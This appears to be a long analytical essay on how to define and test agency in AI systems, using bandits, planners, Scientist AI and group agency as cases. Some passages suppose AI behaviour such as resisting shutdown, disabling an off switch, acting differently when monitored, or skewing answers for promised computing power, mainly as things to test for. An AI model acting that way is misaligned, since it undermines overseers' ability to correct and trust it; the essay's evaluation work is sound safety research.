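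They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Tom Everitt, a co-author, extended this to biology in the comments on the blog post. He regarded a spinal reflex as the result of a decision by evolution, because people would have ended up with different reflexes under other evolutionary conditions. He contrasted such reflexes with "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

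If only the training process adapts, a change in the world can't affect the policy until the next training run, which the system's operators can inspect or cancel. If the deployed system adapts by itself, they have to monitor it while it is working.

### Swapping the arms of a bandit

An appendix to the paper applies the method to a bandit. The graph shows two pulls and their rewards, with arrows from the first pull and its reward to the policy for the second. Simplifying this graph leaves one choice, one reward, and an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy. The procedure labels the choice a decision and the reward its utility, so a learning bandit counts as an agent under this method.

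Suppose headline A gets clicks from 70% of readers and B from 30%, the same odds as for the mouse's two directions. After 1,000 rounds, an experimenter swaps the two rates. We can compare four programs:

- A fixed rule always shows A, because a programmer wrote it that way.
- A frozen policy also always shows A, because it learned from earlier data that A was better and then stopped learning.
- Two live learners use epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, so each has shown A about 950 times and B about 50 times. One estimates click rates with a plain average of all its results, and the other with a running estimate that gives more weight to recent ones.

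The first two programs keep showing A and now get clicks from 30% of readers. What the frozen policy learned makes no difference to how it responds. Both live learners will eventually switch to B, but at very different speeds. For the plain average, the estimate for A after n further pulls of A is, in expectation,

(950 × 0.7 + n × 0.3) / (950 + n).

This falls to 0.5 when n is 950. The running estimate instead moves a tenth of the way towards each new result:

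new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate).

With a step size of 0.1, the expected estimate after n further pulls is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 0.5 at the seventh pull.

To switch, a learner also has to discover that B has improved. The plain-average learner shows B about 50 times in the next 1,000 rounds, which raises B's average from 0.3 to 0.5. The two averages meet after about 1,000 rounds, which is as long as the whole history before the swap. If the swap came after a million rounds, they would take about another million to meet. The learner with the running estimate is slowed mainly by how rarely it tries B, and its expected estimates cross after about 22 rounds. Actual runs vary because each reward is either 0 or 1.

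The answer to whether a program adapts therefore depends on how long the observer watches and on what is inside the boundary:

| Version | First 100 rounds after the swap | First 2,000 rounds | A year, with the maintainers inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | No | No | Yes, if they replace rules that stop working |
| Frozen policy | No | No | Yes, if they retrain it on new data |
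| Learner with plain average | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learner with step size 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and name regret as one measure of effectiveness. The plain-average learner loses about 380 clicks by showing A before its estimates cross, compared with about 8 for the learner with the running estimate. But adapting faster makes a learner less accurate when nothing changes. With a step size of 0.1, the running estimate has a typical error of about 0.1, so the learner often can't tell a click rate of 0.52 from one of 0.48, while the plain average gets more accurate with every pull.

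The same post cites Dennett's distinction between systems that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. Both learners adapt by experience, and they have to lose clicks before they change. A planner that understood a message that the click rates had been swapped could show B in the next round.

### From the bandit's reward to the whole system

If a two-armed bandit with a few stored numbers passes the test, very small systems can count as agents under it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition requires much less than some others, such as one by Richard Ngo that includes self-awareness and planning. Passing shows that the bandit chooses headlines for the sake of clicks, which supports Gwern's description of bandits as agents of a kind. The result doesn't count against Reasoner's claim about the macro level, because swapping the arms changes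 only the bandit's own reward.

In a macro-level test, researchers have to change an outcome outside that reward and see whether the whole system responds. For example, they could simulate the news site's readers so that misleading headlines lead more of them to cancel their subscriptions. They would keep every headline's click rate the same and replace each lost subscriber with a new visitor who clicks just as often. The bandit's data would then look the same, and it would go on choosing as before. If the site still started showing fewer misleading headlines, some other part of it, perhaps the engineers, would be responding to the cancellations. The researchers could then apply the two checks to determine whether the site values subscriptions for their own sake or only for the money they bring in.

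A similar experiment could test for self-preservation. In the simulation, showing one headline would delay a planned shutdown without affecting that headline's click rate. An ordinary bandit should show the headline no more often than before. MacDermott and colleagues state that content recommenders are somewhat goal-directed but have no drive for self-preservation. That is plausible for simple recommenders, but their post doesn't report an experiment.

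The result of this test also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. An earlier proposal for stopping recommenders from pushing people towards extreme views was to reward them for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for actual clicks, so that they would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that this depends on where the user model comes from. If developers train it on past clicks, as is common, a change in how content affects people's opinions will change the data, then the model's predictions, and finally the recommendations. The recommender together with this training process therefore adapts to its own influence on people, even though the recommender alone, with its user model fixed, does not. This doesn't make changed opinions a goal of the system, since they may only be a means to more predicted clicks, but the difference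 may not matter to a user who has become more extreme.

A whole system can also have a goal that none of its parts has. In a common reinforcement learning design called actor-critic, a critic predicts the reward from each action and an actor picks the action with the best prediction. If an experimenter changes the effects of the actions but holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor doesn't respond. The critic responds, but only to keep its predictions accurate. The procedure therefore finds two agents, neither of which has the reward as its utility. But when both can adapt, the pair moves to whichever action now brings the most reward.

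Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could also describe the pair as a single reward-seeking agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, proved this for a simple case with one action. They count a higher-level description as valid if it gives the same results as the detailed one under every intervention it covers. Any fixed rule is optimal for a utility that never varies, so they also define a "non-trivial" agent as one whose policy differs between some circumstances.

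They then prove that non-trivial agency can't appear at the higher level if none of the parts behind a decision ever changes its policy. The proof assumes that the higher-level description keeps different inputs to the decision distinct, and that each of the description's possible settings corresponds to some setting of the parts. A site made entirely of fixed rules therefore doesn't become an agent, in this sense, just because we describe it as a whole. The result doesn't apply if one of the parts behind the decision is a learning bandit.

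Jørgensen and colleagues tested how well the single-agent description predicts the behavior of systems whose parts do adapt. They simulated 1,000 citizens of five countries voting on pollution levels, changed the citizens' preferences, and predicted the new levels by treating each country as one agent. As with the news site's three services, the result depended on the voting rule. Compared with predicting no change, the single-agent prediction reduced the error by 88.6% when the median vote won and by 95.0% under a system that charges voters for their effect on others. It increased the error by 9.3% when one randomly chosen citizen decided.

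### False negatives and false positives

A test can miss an agent if it is too short, as with the plain-average learner, or if it leaves the retraining process outside the system's boundary, as with a frozen policy that its developers update every month. The change must also be large enough to change which option is best. If A's click rate falls from 0.7 to 0.6 while B's stays at 0.3, a perfect click-maximiser will keep showing A.

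The system also needs a way to notice the change. A purely greedy learner that estimates B's average at 0.3 may keep showing A for a very long time after the swap, because A's average falls towards 0.3 and nothing prompts the learner to try B again. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* assumed that either all the players could adapt to an intervention or none could. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the method to interventions that only some players can see. This extension suits a news site, where engineers might read about a change in readers' habits weeks before it shows up in the bandit's estimates.

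A system with a frozen policy can still adapt if its inputs include the results of its earlier choices. For example, the policy can map a record of ten failures to a different action. A language model can adapt this way when its prompt contains a record of past attempts, although its weights stay the same. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which builds on the causal definition, ranks adaptation as contextual, parametric or reflective, and this would be contextual adaptation.

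The procedure can also miss an agent whose policy affects its own utility only through another agent's response. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, two agents affect each other's utility, but one of them has only this indirect influence on its own. This breaks the first assumption, and the procedure wrongly labels that agent's decision as a chance event. A threat or a reputation could work this way, so this failure matters for assessing risk.

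False positives often arise when the model leaves out a relevant variable. If it includes a thermometer and the accuracy of its readings but not the designer's blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer a decision that aims at accuracy, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. Kenton and colleagues find this reasonable, since somebody did decide what to build. They accept that these labels depend on the choice of variables, which is one of Abel and colleagues' reasons for calling agency frame-dependent. An assessor who leaves out the programmer could therefore attribute the programmer's pursuit of clicks to a fixed headline rule.

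Chance can also look like adaptation. If both headlines have a click rate of 0.5 and the experimenter lowers both to 0.2, neither headline is better, so an ideal agent wouldn't change its behavior. A real learner might still drift towards one headline after a lucky run of clicks. To allow for this, the experimenter can run many copies of the program, change the rates for half of them, and compare the two groups.

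### Whether anyone can run the test

Ryan Carey, another researcher who works on causal models of agents, commented on zac_kenton's post that the definition works well once the variables have been divided into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but that real systems don't come with this division. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant fights because it represents a desire to save its queen. He thought the definition mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents. Everitt replied that the bandit appendix provides a natural division for any situation that repeats, with ordinary variables being those that vary from round to round and mechanisms being those that persist across rounds.

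This test works well for bandits and less well for more sophisticated systems. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov pointed out that people can change their policy after a single event, and that other people take this into account. A language model agent can also rewrite its plan after reading one message. Leventov also argued that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism or observe it separately, it exists only in the modeller's imagination. This objection is serious for a mechanism such as how readers form their opinions, but not for click rates in a simulator, which an engineer can change by editing two numbers.

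Everitt said the main value of the work was conceptual, and that being able to run the experiment in principle mattered more than being able to run it in practice. A commenter objected that the paper repeatedly mentions "empirical data" and "real systems". The objection is fair, but the experiment is already practical for small pieces of software.

In their paper on the MEG score, MacDermott and colleagues also criticise the method for requiring mechanisms to be labelled by hand and for giving only a yes-or-no answer. Given enough time, both learners get the same "yes", although one adapts about 45 times as fast. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) includes the method among approaches that model agents from the outside, and argues that predicting behaviour without giving beliefs and desires a causal role can't explain the mechanisms behind it. The swapped-arms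 experiment supports this in one respect, because a planner that had to discover the swap from its own results might switch to B after the same 22 rounds as the learner with the running estimate, and the experiment would not distinguish them.

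## Checking the internal mechanism for planning, memory and a model of the world

Suppose two programs play noughts and crosses perfectly. One works out every possible continuation before each move, and the other looks up the position in a table of the first program's answers. Only the first program plans, but nobody could tell them apart by playing against them.

Kagan and colleagues argue that we shouldn't infer agency from behaviour alone, because behaviour would then become the definition of agency and a good imitation would count as the real thing. Their example is programs built to explore as wide a range of actions and situations as possible, which may perform as well as programs built to maximise reward. The example is not ideal, because the exploring programs' behaviour is also much more varied, so an observer could tell the two kinds apart. Still, several researchers have proposed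 looking inside a system for particular features, though they disagree about which ones matter.

### Memory and changing rules

Kagan and colleagues' test, which came up earlier as a reply to frame-dependence, sorts systems into three classes by how they turn an input I into an output R:

- Class I: R(t) = α(t) × I(t) + ε(t)
- Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)
- Class III: R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + ε(t), where T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R(t))

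Here ε is random error and α is a scaling factor that doesn't depend on the input. T is a transformation that can reshape the input and may involve memory. In Class III, the only class that can include agents, the system's own output changes T according to a rule G.

Kagan and colleagues' example of a memristor suggests that a bandit's stored averages count as memory. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage previously applied to it. Kagan and colleagues put it in Class II because its resistance changes according to a fixed law. By the same reasoning, UCB1 belongs in Class II, because its averages change while its formula stays the same.

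However, their Class III example is a memristor with two extra variables that adjust its sensitivity and baseline to its recent activity. These variables also follow fixed equations, so we could call them memory and move the device to Class II. We could reclassify any Class III system with a fixed rule G in the same way, by treating T as part of its memory. The bandit's ambiguous result therefore reflects a general problem with the boundary between the two classes.

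### Planning and commitments

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, was responding to a practical problem. Two papers at the same AI conference were about "agents", but one described language models making medical decisions together and the other described reinforcement learning programs playing games such as hide and seek. Bent proposes three minimum requirements:

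1. The system has a lasting, measurable effect on its environment.
2. It pursues goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapts its goals to the environment instead of having a fixed target.
3. It keeps a representation of the state of the environment, which it updates and carries over from one interaction to the next.

The second requirement is hard to apply strictly. Bent counts an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, although it has one cleaning objective and cannot improve with experience. Its route-finding and trips to the charger apparently count as multi-step planning. UCB1 fails even this weak version of the requirement because it chooses one pull at a time.

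Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires five elements to be at least partly present: perception, intent, affective-conative inference, constraint and feedback. Intent means lasting commitments, and constraint means limits on what the system may do. Affective-conative inference means weighing what matters at the moment and whether it calls for action, though Ferreira doesn't claim that the system has feelings. For example, a personal assistant might receive a critical warning from a system at the user's work, family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The work warning should come first, but a family message that a child had been injured at school should take priority over it.

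Ferreira argues that having the right components is not enough for agency, because a system could have memory, tools, goals and a planner without organising them around an aim. He infers this organisation from patterns of behaviour over time, so his test is only partly internal. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

Other recent proposals depend more directly on a model of the world. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require actions that are grounded in beliefs and desires, follow coherently from a world model, and can be traced to internal states. In *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), the essential ability is modelling what would happen if the system acted in different ways. UCB1 has this ability in a very limited sense, because its average for an arm predicts the reward from pulling it. If that is enough, the criterion excludes very few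 learning systems.

### Measuring how far an action comes from within

Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, studied simulated creatures called animats. An animat moves left or right along the bottom of a 35-by-16 grid, catching some falling blocks and avoiding others. Its "brain" has up to eight nodes, each either on or off. Up to two are sensors, two are motors, and up to four are hidden nodes, which can store information. The researchers evolved 50 populations of 100 animats for 30,000 generations under each of three conditions:

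| Condition | Sensors | Blocks to catch | Blocks to avoid | Runs reaching 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | Size 1 | Size 3 | 49 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | Size 1 | Size 3 | 11 of 50 |
| Hard task | 2 | Sizes 1 and 4 | Sizes 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 |

To find the cause of an action, they looked for the earlier pattern of sensors and hidden nodes that was most strongly linked to it. The strength of a link is, in simplified form,

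α = log₂ [p(pattern | action) / p(pattern | action, with the link cut)],

where the cut is made wherever it makes the least difference. In one example, an animat moves right. The cause of its left motor being off is a combination of one sensor and one hidden node, with a strength of 1.415 bits, or a probability ratio of about 2.7. The cause of its right motor being on is a combination of one sensor and two hidden nodes, with a strength of 0.415 bits. The state of both motors together has the same cause and adds another 0.415 bits.

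Juel and colleagues divide each strength equally among the nodes in the cause. The hidden nodes therefore get half of 1.415 and two thirds of each 0.415, for a total of about 1.26 of the 2.25 bits. By this measure, 56% of the immediate cause of the move came from within.

Successful animats with one sensor had a larger internal share than the baseline animats, apparently because they used memory to make up for the missing sensor. On the hard task, the internal share was similar to the baseline, but the causes involved more nodes. When the researchers traced the causes of the causes back for up to 15 steps, the chains were stronger and lasted longer under both difficult conditions than in the baseline.

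The method applies to single actions, and the same animat can make the same move at different times for different reasons. Juel and colleagues don't say how large the internal share must be for something to count as an agent. They mention a stricter definition, under which an agent must also maintain its own boundary, much as Barandiaran and colleagues require.

### Learning to act for later results

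The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning researchers are largely right to call their systems agents. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) starts from Fred Dretske's theory that action depends on learning. For example, a bird learns to peck at red pellets because a state of its visual system indicates that they are present. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also fits this theory. It learns to output "panda" because an internal pattern indicates a panda, yet it doesn't pursue anything.

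He therefore adds a condition. The process that produces the system's behaviour must include learning and be sensitive to how its outputs affect its later inputs and rewards. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, meets this condition. It keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward from each action in each state, and after each action changes that estimate by

step size × (R + γ × Q_next − Q_now),

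where R is the immediate reward, γ is the weight given to the future, and Q_next is the estimate for the best action in the new state.

Suppose a program can either take 1 point and finish, or take nothing and move to a second state, where it can collect 10 points. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and the step size is 0.5. When it first collects the 10 points, its estimate for that action rises to 5. The next time it moves to the second state, its estimate for moving rises by 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25, which is more than the 1 point it could have taken immediately. A bandit algorithm that recorded only immediate rewards would always estimate the value of moving at 0.

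Butlin concludes that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents, because their choices don't change the state of the environment. He thinks a frozen policy can still be an agent, because its past learning explains what it does. Under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition, bandit systems count as agents and frozen policies don't. They disagree about whether an agent must use the effects of its actions on later situations, or only adapt when its rewards change.

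Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that systems which search ahead using a model of their environment may even act for reasons.

### Five systems compared

The table applies these proposals to five systems. Both bandits are still learning, AlphaZero has finished training, and the language model has fixed weights and uses software that stores its notes. A dagger marks a verdict that the proposal's author gives directly for that kind of system. The other verdicts are inferences from the criteria.

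| Proposal | Thermostat | UCB1 | Contextual bandit | AlphaZero | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kagan and colleagues | No†: it has no memory, or fixed rules | Unclear: its averages could be memory or changing rules | Unclear: so could its coefficients | No: its weights are fixed during play | Unclear: its weights are fixed, but its notes change its responses |
| Bent | No: it reacts without planning | No: it chooses one pull at a time | Probably not: it learns about readers but plans no steps | Probably: it plans and tracks the board, though its goal is fixed | Possibly†: if it affects its environment, tracks state and pursues a goal |
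| Ferreira | No†: it only reacts | Probably not: it has no commitments to weigh | Probably not: it responds to readers but has no commitments to weigh | Yes†: a self-play game program is his example of an autonomous agent | Yes† for a coding agent: it acts for a developer |
| Juel and colleagues (internal share) | Low: the temperature drives the switch | High: stored results determine the pull | Medium: the reader's features also matter | Low: each move traces back to the board | Unknown: the system is too large for the calculation |
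| Butlin | No†: it doesn't learn | No†: its pulls don't change the situation | No: its choices don't affect which reader comes next | Yes: it learned moves for their later results | Only if its training rewarded sequences of actions |
| Do they agree? | Yes | No: the internal share is high, but most verdicts are negative | Partly: no clear yes, but some doubt | No: three favour agency and two don't | No: the verdict depends on design and training |

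By Juel and colleagues' measure, UCB1 surprisingly has a larger internal share than AlphaZero. When UCB1 picks an arm, it has no information about the current situation, so its stored results are the whole immediate cause. AlphaZero does far more internal computation, but if it starts a new search for each move, the causes of the move trace back to the position on the board. The measure shows how much an action depends on the system's past, not how much planning went into it.

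Ferreira's verdict on game programs also makes the case against UCB1 less certain. AlphaZero always has the same goal and never has to decide whether a situation calls for action. If it still counts as weighing what matters because it evaluates positions, then UCB1 might count too, because its index balances reward against uncertainty.

Bent treats recommendation systems as a borderline case, which leaves some doubt about the contextual bandit. They may qualify as agents if they remember users, clearly pursue a goal and affect what users do, but many don't.

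### Simple organisms and habits

Bacteria are a difficult case for a planning requirement. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims towards food by comparing current conditions with those a few seconds earlier, adjusting the sensitivity of its receptors as it swims. It would probably pass Kagan and colleagues' test, since their Class III device imitates this kind of adjustment. But it would fail Bent's planning requirement, although Bent's list is meant for AI systems.

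Butlin's formal definition excludes organisms that don't learn. He admits that the learning requirement needs further defence, because it isn't obvious why evolution couldn't play the same role as learning. He keeps the requirement because thermostats would otherwise count as agents, as would plants such as the scarlet gilia, which changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer. But he also writes that goals may come from a history of selection, which could mean that some simple organisms are agents after all.

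*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) compares habitual human thinking with reinforcement learning systems that look up an action without planning. It argues that these systems may have a kind of intent too, since we accept that people can act intentionally whether they plan or act out of habit.

A planning requirement can also miss risky behaviour. Butlin describes Monte Carlo control, a method that records the total reward following each action and favours the actions with the highest averages. The method doesn't represent which situations its actions lead to. In the earlier example of a system that could acquire a resource, a Monte Carlo learner that tried both options over ten rounds would learn to acquire it, but an inspector would find no plan or world model inside the learner.

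### Looking inside large networks

A bandit is easy to inspect because its whole mechanism is a few lines of code and some stored numbers. Juel and colleagues used tiny brains so that they could analyse them completely. The number of possible states grows from 256 with eight on/off nodes to about 10³⁰ with a hundred. The researchers point out that we can record every parameter of a network like AlphaGo's and still lack a principled way to explain why it made a particular move.

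A large network may also lack separate parts for planning, memory and modelling the world. *Feedback is central to agency* describes a self-driving car that searches for an explanation of its sensor data and a plan of action at the same time. One candidate might be "there are vehicles here and here, so slow down". The car would be planning without a separate planner.

Researchers can partly check for these mechanisms. Arghal and colleagues reconstructed a rough map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, which is evidence that the model represents the grid. However, a network can contain information that it doesn't use. To show that the model uses its map, researchers would have to change the part of its activity that encodes a wall and see whether its route changes as expected.

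### Grades instead of a single verdict

Bent grades each system that meets the minimum requirements as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. A language model assistant that manages a calendar, books travel and makes calls is intermediate on everything except learning, where it is at the threshold. The robot vacuum is intermediate on coherence and autonomy, at the threshold on interaction and goals, and weakest on learning.

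These profiles are more informative than a yes or no, but the minimum requirements discard some of the information. UCB1 learns while in use, so it would probably score higher on learning than both the assistant and the vacuum, but it gets no profile because it doesn't plan. For a risk assessment, it would be better to grade every system without a cut-off. The grades shouldn't be averaged, though, since fast learning doesn't make up for an inability to plan.

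The grades still depend on judgement. Bent calls for quantitative measures and describes the example profiles as purely illustrative, so two assessors could reasonably grade the same system differently. Lawmakers may also need a definite threshold, but they could set one for a particular property, such as how many steps a system can take without human approval.

### Whether a hidden difference matters

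People who prefer behavioural tests can reply that a hidden mechanism matters only if it makes a difference in some possible situation. MacDermott and colleagues interpret agency as "acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction", which doesn't require any particular mechanism. If we changed the rules of noughts and crosses so that three in a row loses, the program that searches would play well as soon as it was given the new rules, while the other would keep using its old table. If two programs did the same thing in every possible situation, including after changes like this, the difference in mechanism wouldn't affect anyone who dealt with them.

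Some of Kagan and colleagues' arguments fit this reply. They point out that the best poker player may lose with bad cards but would have won with different ones. This is a reason to consider behaviour in other situations, but it doesn't show that we must look inside the player. They also test their devices from outside, by feeding in a regular signal and comparing it with the output. A device with memory responds differently to the same input depending on what came before, and in the adaptive device this pattern drifts over time.

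Butlin would reject the reply, because he thinks agency depends on a system's history. In his view, a network trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement learning agent does is not an agent, even if it behaves identically. He also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. This may be defensible as a theory of agency, but it doesn't help much in assessing risk, because if the original network had learned to disable its off switch, an exact copy would do the same.

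The behavioural reply is right in principle, but nobody can test every possible situation. A system that takes ten steps, with ten possible observations at each, can go through ten billion different sequences. Inspecting the mechanism can sometimes cover all of them at once. An engineer who reads UCB1's code can see that only the stored rewards and counts affect its choices, so it won't favour a headline for delaying a shutdown unless the delay changes the rewards it receives. Nobody can yet get a comparable guarantee from the weights of a large language model, but inspecting the model can help testers choose which situations to try. For example, if its internal activity seems to track whether anyone is monitoring it, they can vary the monitoring and see whether its actions change.

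## Judging a system assembled from many parts

An assessor could inspect every component of a system, find no agent among them, and wrongly conclude that the whole system isn't an agent. The reply to Gwern relied on the fact that a whole can lack a property that its parts have. The reverse is also possible, as when three flutes play a chord that no single flute could.

### A planner, a written goal and an executor

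One proposal, inspired largely by Drexler's work, separates four features that an effective agent needs:

- Goals are what the agent acts to achieve.
- Implementation capacity is the means of carrying out actions, such as tools, money or employees.
- Situational awareness is knowledge of the circumstances, including which facts matter.
- Planning capacity is the ability to turn a goal and a description of the situation into an action that is likely to help.

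Scaffolding connects these features by passing information between them. The features are hard to separate within one person, but people often divide them among themselves. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma, the goal comes from the patient's wishes and the doctor supplies the other features.

Suppose a news site wants 1,000 new subscribers in a month and builds a system to get them. The goal is a line in a text file. The planner is a language model that suggests a next step for whatever goal and situation it receives, and it would plan just as readily for losing subscribers. The executor is a program that edits web pages and sends emails on instruction. A counter records new subscriptions, and a short script passes text between the other parts. The system might run like this:

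1. The script sends the planner the goal and the counter's latest figure, 200 new subscribers after ten days.
2. The planner suggests a discount for readers who have used up their free articles.
3. The executor adds the offer to the site.
4. Two days later the counter shows 150 more subscribers. The script passes this on, and the planner recommends keeping the offer.
5. The following week almost nobody takes the discount. The planner receives that result too and suggests a free trial instead.

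No part of this system pursues subscribers by itself. The file does nothing, the executor carries out any instruction, and the planner works equally well for the opposite goal. Yet we can use the goal of gaining subscribers to predict what the whole system will do, including its change of method when the discount stops working. If an engineer edited the file to ask for fewer complaints, the same parts would together pursue that instead. If she disconnected the executor, the system would be a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

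Whether this is agency still depends on the definition. Under Jørgensen and colleagues' theorem, the system may not qualify, because the planner's policy is frozen and its plans change only when the script sends it new results. But an operator can better predict what the system will do next from the goal.

The example also assumes that the planner has no goals of its own. This seems possible in principle, since people can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it. In practice, developers may find it hard to train a strong general planner without accidentally giving it goals, or someone may add them deliberately. One check is to give the planner many unrelated goals, including opposite ones, and look for something its plans have in common. If it recommends buying more computing power whether the site wants to gain subscribers or lose them, the written goal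 doesn't explain that advice.

### Taking the bandit out

A bandit in this system would probably belong to the executor. Once the planner has decided on a discount, the bandit could choose between three wordings of the offer. Suppose 3%, 2% and 1% of readers subscribe when they see the three versions. After some exploration, the bandit shows the best one nearly all the time and gets close to 300 subscribers from 10,000 readers. If an engineer replaces it with a random choice, about 200 of the same readers subscribe.

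The system is now slower, but it still pursues subscribers. The counter shows the lower figure, and the planner can respond by extending the offer or picking a wording itself. If the engineer removes the planner and keeps the bandit, the site continues to improve the wording of a discount that readers may no longer want, and no part of the system looks for an alternative.

The result would be different if the bandit chose between whole strategies and the language model only drafted them. Removing the bandit would then stop the system from learning which strategies work. To find out which parts matter, an assessor can remove them one at a time and repeat the earlier test for adaptation on what is left. If two parts can do the same job, each will look unimportant when removed alone, so the assessor may also have to remove parts in pairs.

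### Scientist AI and its critics

The planner in the subscription system is useful even without an executor, and some researchers want to build very capable AI that only answers questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One component generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could consult it, or use it to check an AI agent's proposed actions and block those likely to do harm.

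Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can also derive good experiments from its predictions, without reinforcement learning agents. A standard method is to rank experiments by how much uncertainty each is expected to remove. Suppose two theories about a drug are equally likely, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which is right. In one experiment, both theories predict success with a probability of 0.5, so we would learn nothing from the result about which theory is right. In another, the first theory predicts success with a probability of 0.9 and the second with a probability of 0.1. Whatever the result, one theory would then have a probability of 0.9, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The second experiment would therefore remove 0.53 bits, and the system can recommend it by calculation alone.

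However, this procedure is close to a bandit algorithm whose reward is information. If a laboratory robot automatically ran the top-ranked experiment and sent back the result, the combined system would choose, observe and update as a bandit does. It would probably count as an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would switch experiments if a different one became more informative. So the claim that no agent is needed is plausible for the predictor but doubtful for an automated laboratory, unless "agent" means something with goals beyond learning from its experiments.

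In the summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* posted for online discussion, the team concedes that people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal, acting on the answer, and continuing to feed it the observations that followed. The team treats this as misuse, to be prevented by technical guardrails, security and law. To stop agency from arising by accident, the team would use a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the world. Users could also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. In the earlier climate model example, that question would have produced the forecast of 10 degrees, because nobody in the imagined world would have reacted to it.

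In the comments on the post, one critic argued that the line between predictors and agents is much less sharp than this. Someone could train a program only to classify chess moves by quality, and it would become a chess player as soon as someone labelled its outputs "moves". The critic also doubted that the safeguards would still work on a system with superhuman ability. For example, several models of the world might fit all the data, and a superintelligent system could choose between them without anyone noticing. Another commenter thought that a system becomes an agent once people plan to carry out the experiments it suggests.

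A defender of the general approach replied that training matters more than use, and described a range of cases. At one extreme, a competent system that takes many actions per second for years and learns from a company's share price is almost certainly a powerful agent. Reinforcement learning on language models is less extreme, with shorter tasks and looser contact with the world. At the other extreme are systems whose outputs are scored directly in training, regardless of what those outputs cause. The critic accepted this range, but thought people could easily build an agent around a predictor by accident, even without a feedback loop.

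The defender's best argument is that a dangerous agent selects outputs to bring about some outcome, and so has to take account of how people will respond, whereas an ideal predictor selects whichever answer is true, however people will use it. Researchers could test for this difference by asking a predictor how likely a drug is to work. In half the trials, they would promise it more computing power for an answer above 0.5, and in the other half for an answer below 0.5. The evidence about the drug is the same, so a predictor should give the same answer in both. If its answers shifted towards the rewarded side, the predictor itself would be choosing answers for their effects. A system that recognised the test could hide this, so a negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one.

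That experiment would not settle whether the predictor and the laboratory together form an agent. To test that, researchers would have to connect them, change the effects of the experiments, and see what outcome the combined system maintains. They would also need to compare training methods that produce equally capable systems. A third commenter pointed out that agency may make a system more capable for the same computing power. A less agentic method might then need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the additional training could restore some of the agency. The commenter suspected that only experiments could show which effect is larger.

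The current arguments support both the critics' claim that a harmless predictor can be part of an agent and the defender's claim that this doesn't make the predictor itself an agent.

### Signs that a group acts as one

Many systems contain several parts that already count as agents, and the question is then whether the group is a further agent. Philosophers have studied this in committees and companies. Jørgensen and colleagues include List and Pettit's 2011 work on group agency among the foundations of the subject. A standard problem in that literature concerns groups that have to give reasons for their decisions. Suppose a news site's rule is to publish a story only if it is both accurate and important, and three editors vote:

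| | Accurate? | Important? | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Editor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every editor is consistent, but the majority's three answers together break the site's rule. The editors can fix this by voting only on accuracy and importance and then applying the rule, but the site will then publish a story that two of the three would reject. To predict what the site will do, an observer has to know its procedure and its earlier judgements as well as what most of its editors want.

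Many philosophical accounts of group agency require more than consistent decisions, for instance that members form mental models of one another. Jørgensen and colleagues ask only whether we can predict a group's behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. On their view, a group needs neither a leader nor a shared objective to count as an agent. A jazz band can improvise without a conductor, and the buyers and sellers in a market want different things.

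An assessor can look for four signs that a group is acting as one agent:

| Sign | How to test for it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | Give one member a fact and see whether the others act on it | Members use the same information for separate purposes, like readers of a newspaper |
| Division of labour towards one outcome | Check whether members do different jobs that are useful only in combination | A designer assigned the jobs |
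| Recovery when a part is removed | Remove a member and see whether the others change what they do to reach the same outcome | A spare copy takes over and nothing else changes |
| Better prediction from a group goal | Change the circumstances and compare predictions from the group's goal with predictions from each member's own rule | The predictions from the members' rules left out how they affect one another |

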